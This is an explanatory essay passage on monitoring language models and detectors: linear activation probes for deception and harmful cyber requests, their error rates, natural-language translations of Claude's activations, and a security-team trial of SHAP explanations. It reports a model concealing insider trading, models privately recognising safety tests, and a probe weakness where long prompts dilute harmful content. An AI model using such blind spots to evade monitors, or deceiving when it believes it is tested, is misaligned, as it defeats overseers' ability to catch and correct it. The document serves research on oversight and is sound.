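Some companies that run large language models use supervised detectors to watch the models themselves. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a logistic regression that uses these numbers as its features. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ,

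score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

where w contains one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. The probe turns the score into a probability and raises an alarm above a threshold, just as the machine-fault detector does. Its training data are texts that people have labelled, for example as honest or deceptive. Probes are cheap to run because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

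Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested whether probes could detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They trained the probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The team still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 1% of the alarms at that threshold would be correct.

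Google DeepMind has studied probes for another purpose, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe with more elaborate probes and with language models asked to classify each request. The table covers the linear probe, the probe they selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model.

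| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Harmful requests missed in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

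The linear probe misses almost all harmful requests in long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1, the average is 1.5 with 50 other tokens but almost exactly −1 with 900,000. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short request still stands out. However, it raises more false alarms on long harmless prompts, because they contain many more windows that could score high by chance.

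Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as serious as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. Even so, the selected probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. One remedy is to use the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

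This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The rates in the table come from test sets, some of them artificial, so they do not measure how the probes perform in service. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against people who adapt their requests to avoid detection.

### Why a simple formula does not make a probe interpretable

A linear probe has the same form as the machine-fault detector, and each feature's contribution to its output can be calculated just as exactly. But the probe's features are unnamed numbers that a neural network developed during its own training, so an engineer can't interpret them as readily as vibration.

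Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the difficulty with three artificial neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A probe for cats could weight neurons 1 and 2 at 1 each and neuron 3 at 0, and raise an alarm above 1.5. Text about cats scores 2 and text about chairs or bread scores 1, so the probe works perfectly. Its attribution for a cat alarm is "neuron 1: 1, neuron 2: 1". A reader who does not already know the code learns nothing from this, and neuron 1 contributes the same amount when the text is about chairs.

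Real models have thousands of activations per token, so a person can follow the probe's arithmetic without understanding why it produced a given score. The selected Gemini probe is even harder to follow because it passes the activations through a small neural network before scoring them.

Shortcuts are hard to rule out by inspecting a probe's weights. For example, the weights would not reveal whether a probe trained to detect lying responds partly to the subject of lying. The Gemini results suggest a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues tested the selected probe on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and its false alarm rate was nearly ten times higher than on ordinary prompts. They found this without having to interpret the probe's weights.

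How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the probe detects. A reviewer can often check an alarm about a dangerous request by reading the request. In a long prompt, the selected probe's highest-scoring windows could also show roughly where to look, but not exactly, because a token's activations carry information about the text before it. An alarm about deception is harder to check because a deceptive answer may look exactly like an honest one. In that case, the reviewer needs some way to interpret the activations.

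### Translating a model's activity into text

Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, has built tools that attempt this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model as a pair. The first copy turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry much of the information. The team measured success as

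1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a text that carries no information scores 0. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable partly because both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the texts describe something the model uses. In one test, Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The team edited the text to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

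The translations also helped explain why an early, pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the team to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. As in the COVID-19 audit, the explanation pointed to a possible cause, and a separate check confirmed it.

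The translations often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a translation might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of neighbouring tokens. An investigator with time to compare many translations can use these rules of thumb, but someone who sees only one translation alongside an alarm cannot.

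Some of the most important claims cannot be tested against a known answer. One is that a model represents a situation as a safety test without saying so, which could make its good behaviour in the test misleading. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the translations put this unspoken awareness above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model seldom mentioned it in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check such figures only indirectly. The translations indicated awareness more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when the team made the tests more realistic. Both results would be expected if the translations were roughly right, but neither gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

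Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what the models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, therefore considers it more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor that relied only on translations of activations would be risky, because an invented detail could raise a false alarm and an incomplete translation could hide something serious.

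### A field trial in a security team

None of this work measures whether explanations help the people who respond to alarms from deployed detectors. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the few trials to attempt this, which added an explanation tool to the software of a working security team. The team's 11 analysts used a detector that classified files, such as PDFs, as malicious or benign. For each file, the tool listed the ten most influential features according to a version of SHAP, with red bars for features that pointed to malware and green bars for those that pointed to a harmless file.

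The researchers recorded the analysts' clicks in the background to avoid interrupting them. Over 36 days with an older explanation tool and 43 days with a new one, the detector raised 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of these for further investigation. They opened the older tool in two of the nine cases promoted in the first period, and the new tool in two of the eight promoted in the second. The researchers had expected a new tool to be used more, and had given a day of training on it.

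The trial could not show whether explanations improved decisions. Cases in which analysts opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it. However, each average covers only two cases, and one of the later cases stayed open for almost a day. Only one of the 11 analysts answered the survey about trust.

Part of the problem was that the tool sat in a folding menu in a separate program, while the analysts did most of their work in the incident-tracking system. Some had also missed the training. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also give a more basic reason, that checking the detector was not part of the analysts' job. The analysts had several sources of evidence, often contradictory, including the suspicious file itself. Working out the reason for the detector's output was seldom the fastest way to decide about the file. This fits the interviews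 in which analysts asked mainly for facts about the event.

The analysis covers only the 17 promoted cases and leaves out the 2,817 alerts that the analysts did not promote. If explanations helped analysts dismiss false alarms faster, the effect would be among those 2,817 alerts, so the analysis could have missed it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintained the detector, and found more interest in its explanations. These maintainers look for wrong predictions, work out the right answers, and add useful cases to the training data, so they have a reason to ask how the model works. All three said the tool lacked a measure of confidence. They also found a list of ten features hard to judge without the totals for and against, because many smaller contributions can outweigh the ten largest.

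Most other research has been done outside live operations. *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* found that analysts did not clearly understand how two security tools produced their scores, and so mistrusted or misused the tools. Analysts with more education or experience did not perform better. These findings suggest that analysts need some account of what a score means, even if they won't open an explanation for each alarm. *Survey Perspective* (2025) tested alerts with explanations on mock dashboards, which can show what analysts like but not what they open during a busy shift.

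A security team could fill much of this gap with its own logs. It would show explanations on a random half of its alarms, record the time and decision for every alarm, and later investigate a sample of the dismissed alarms to find out how many were real attacks.
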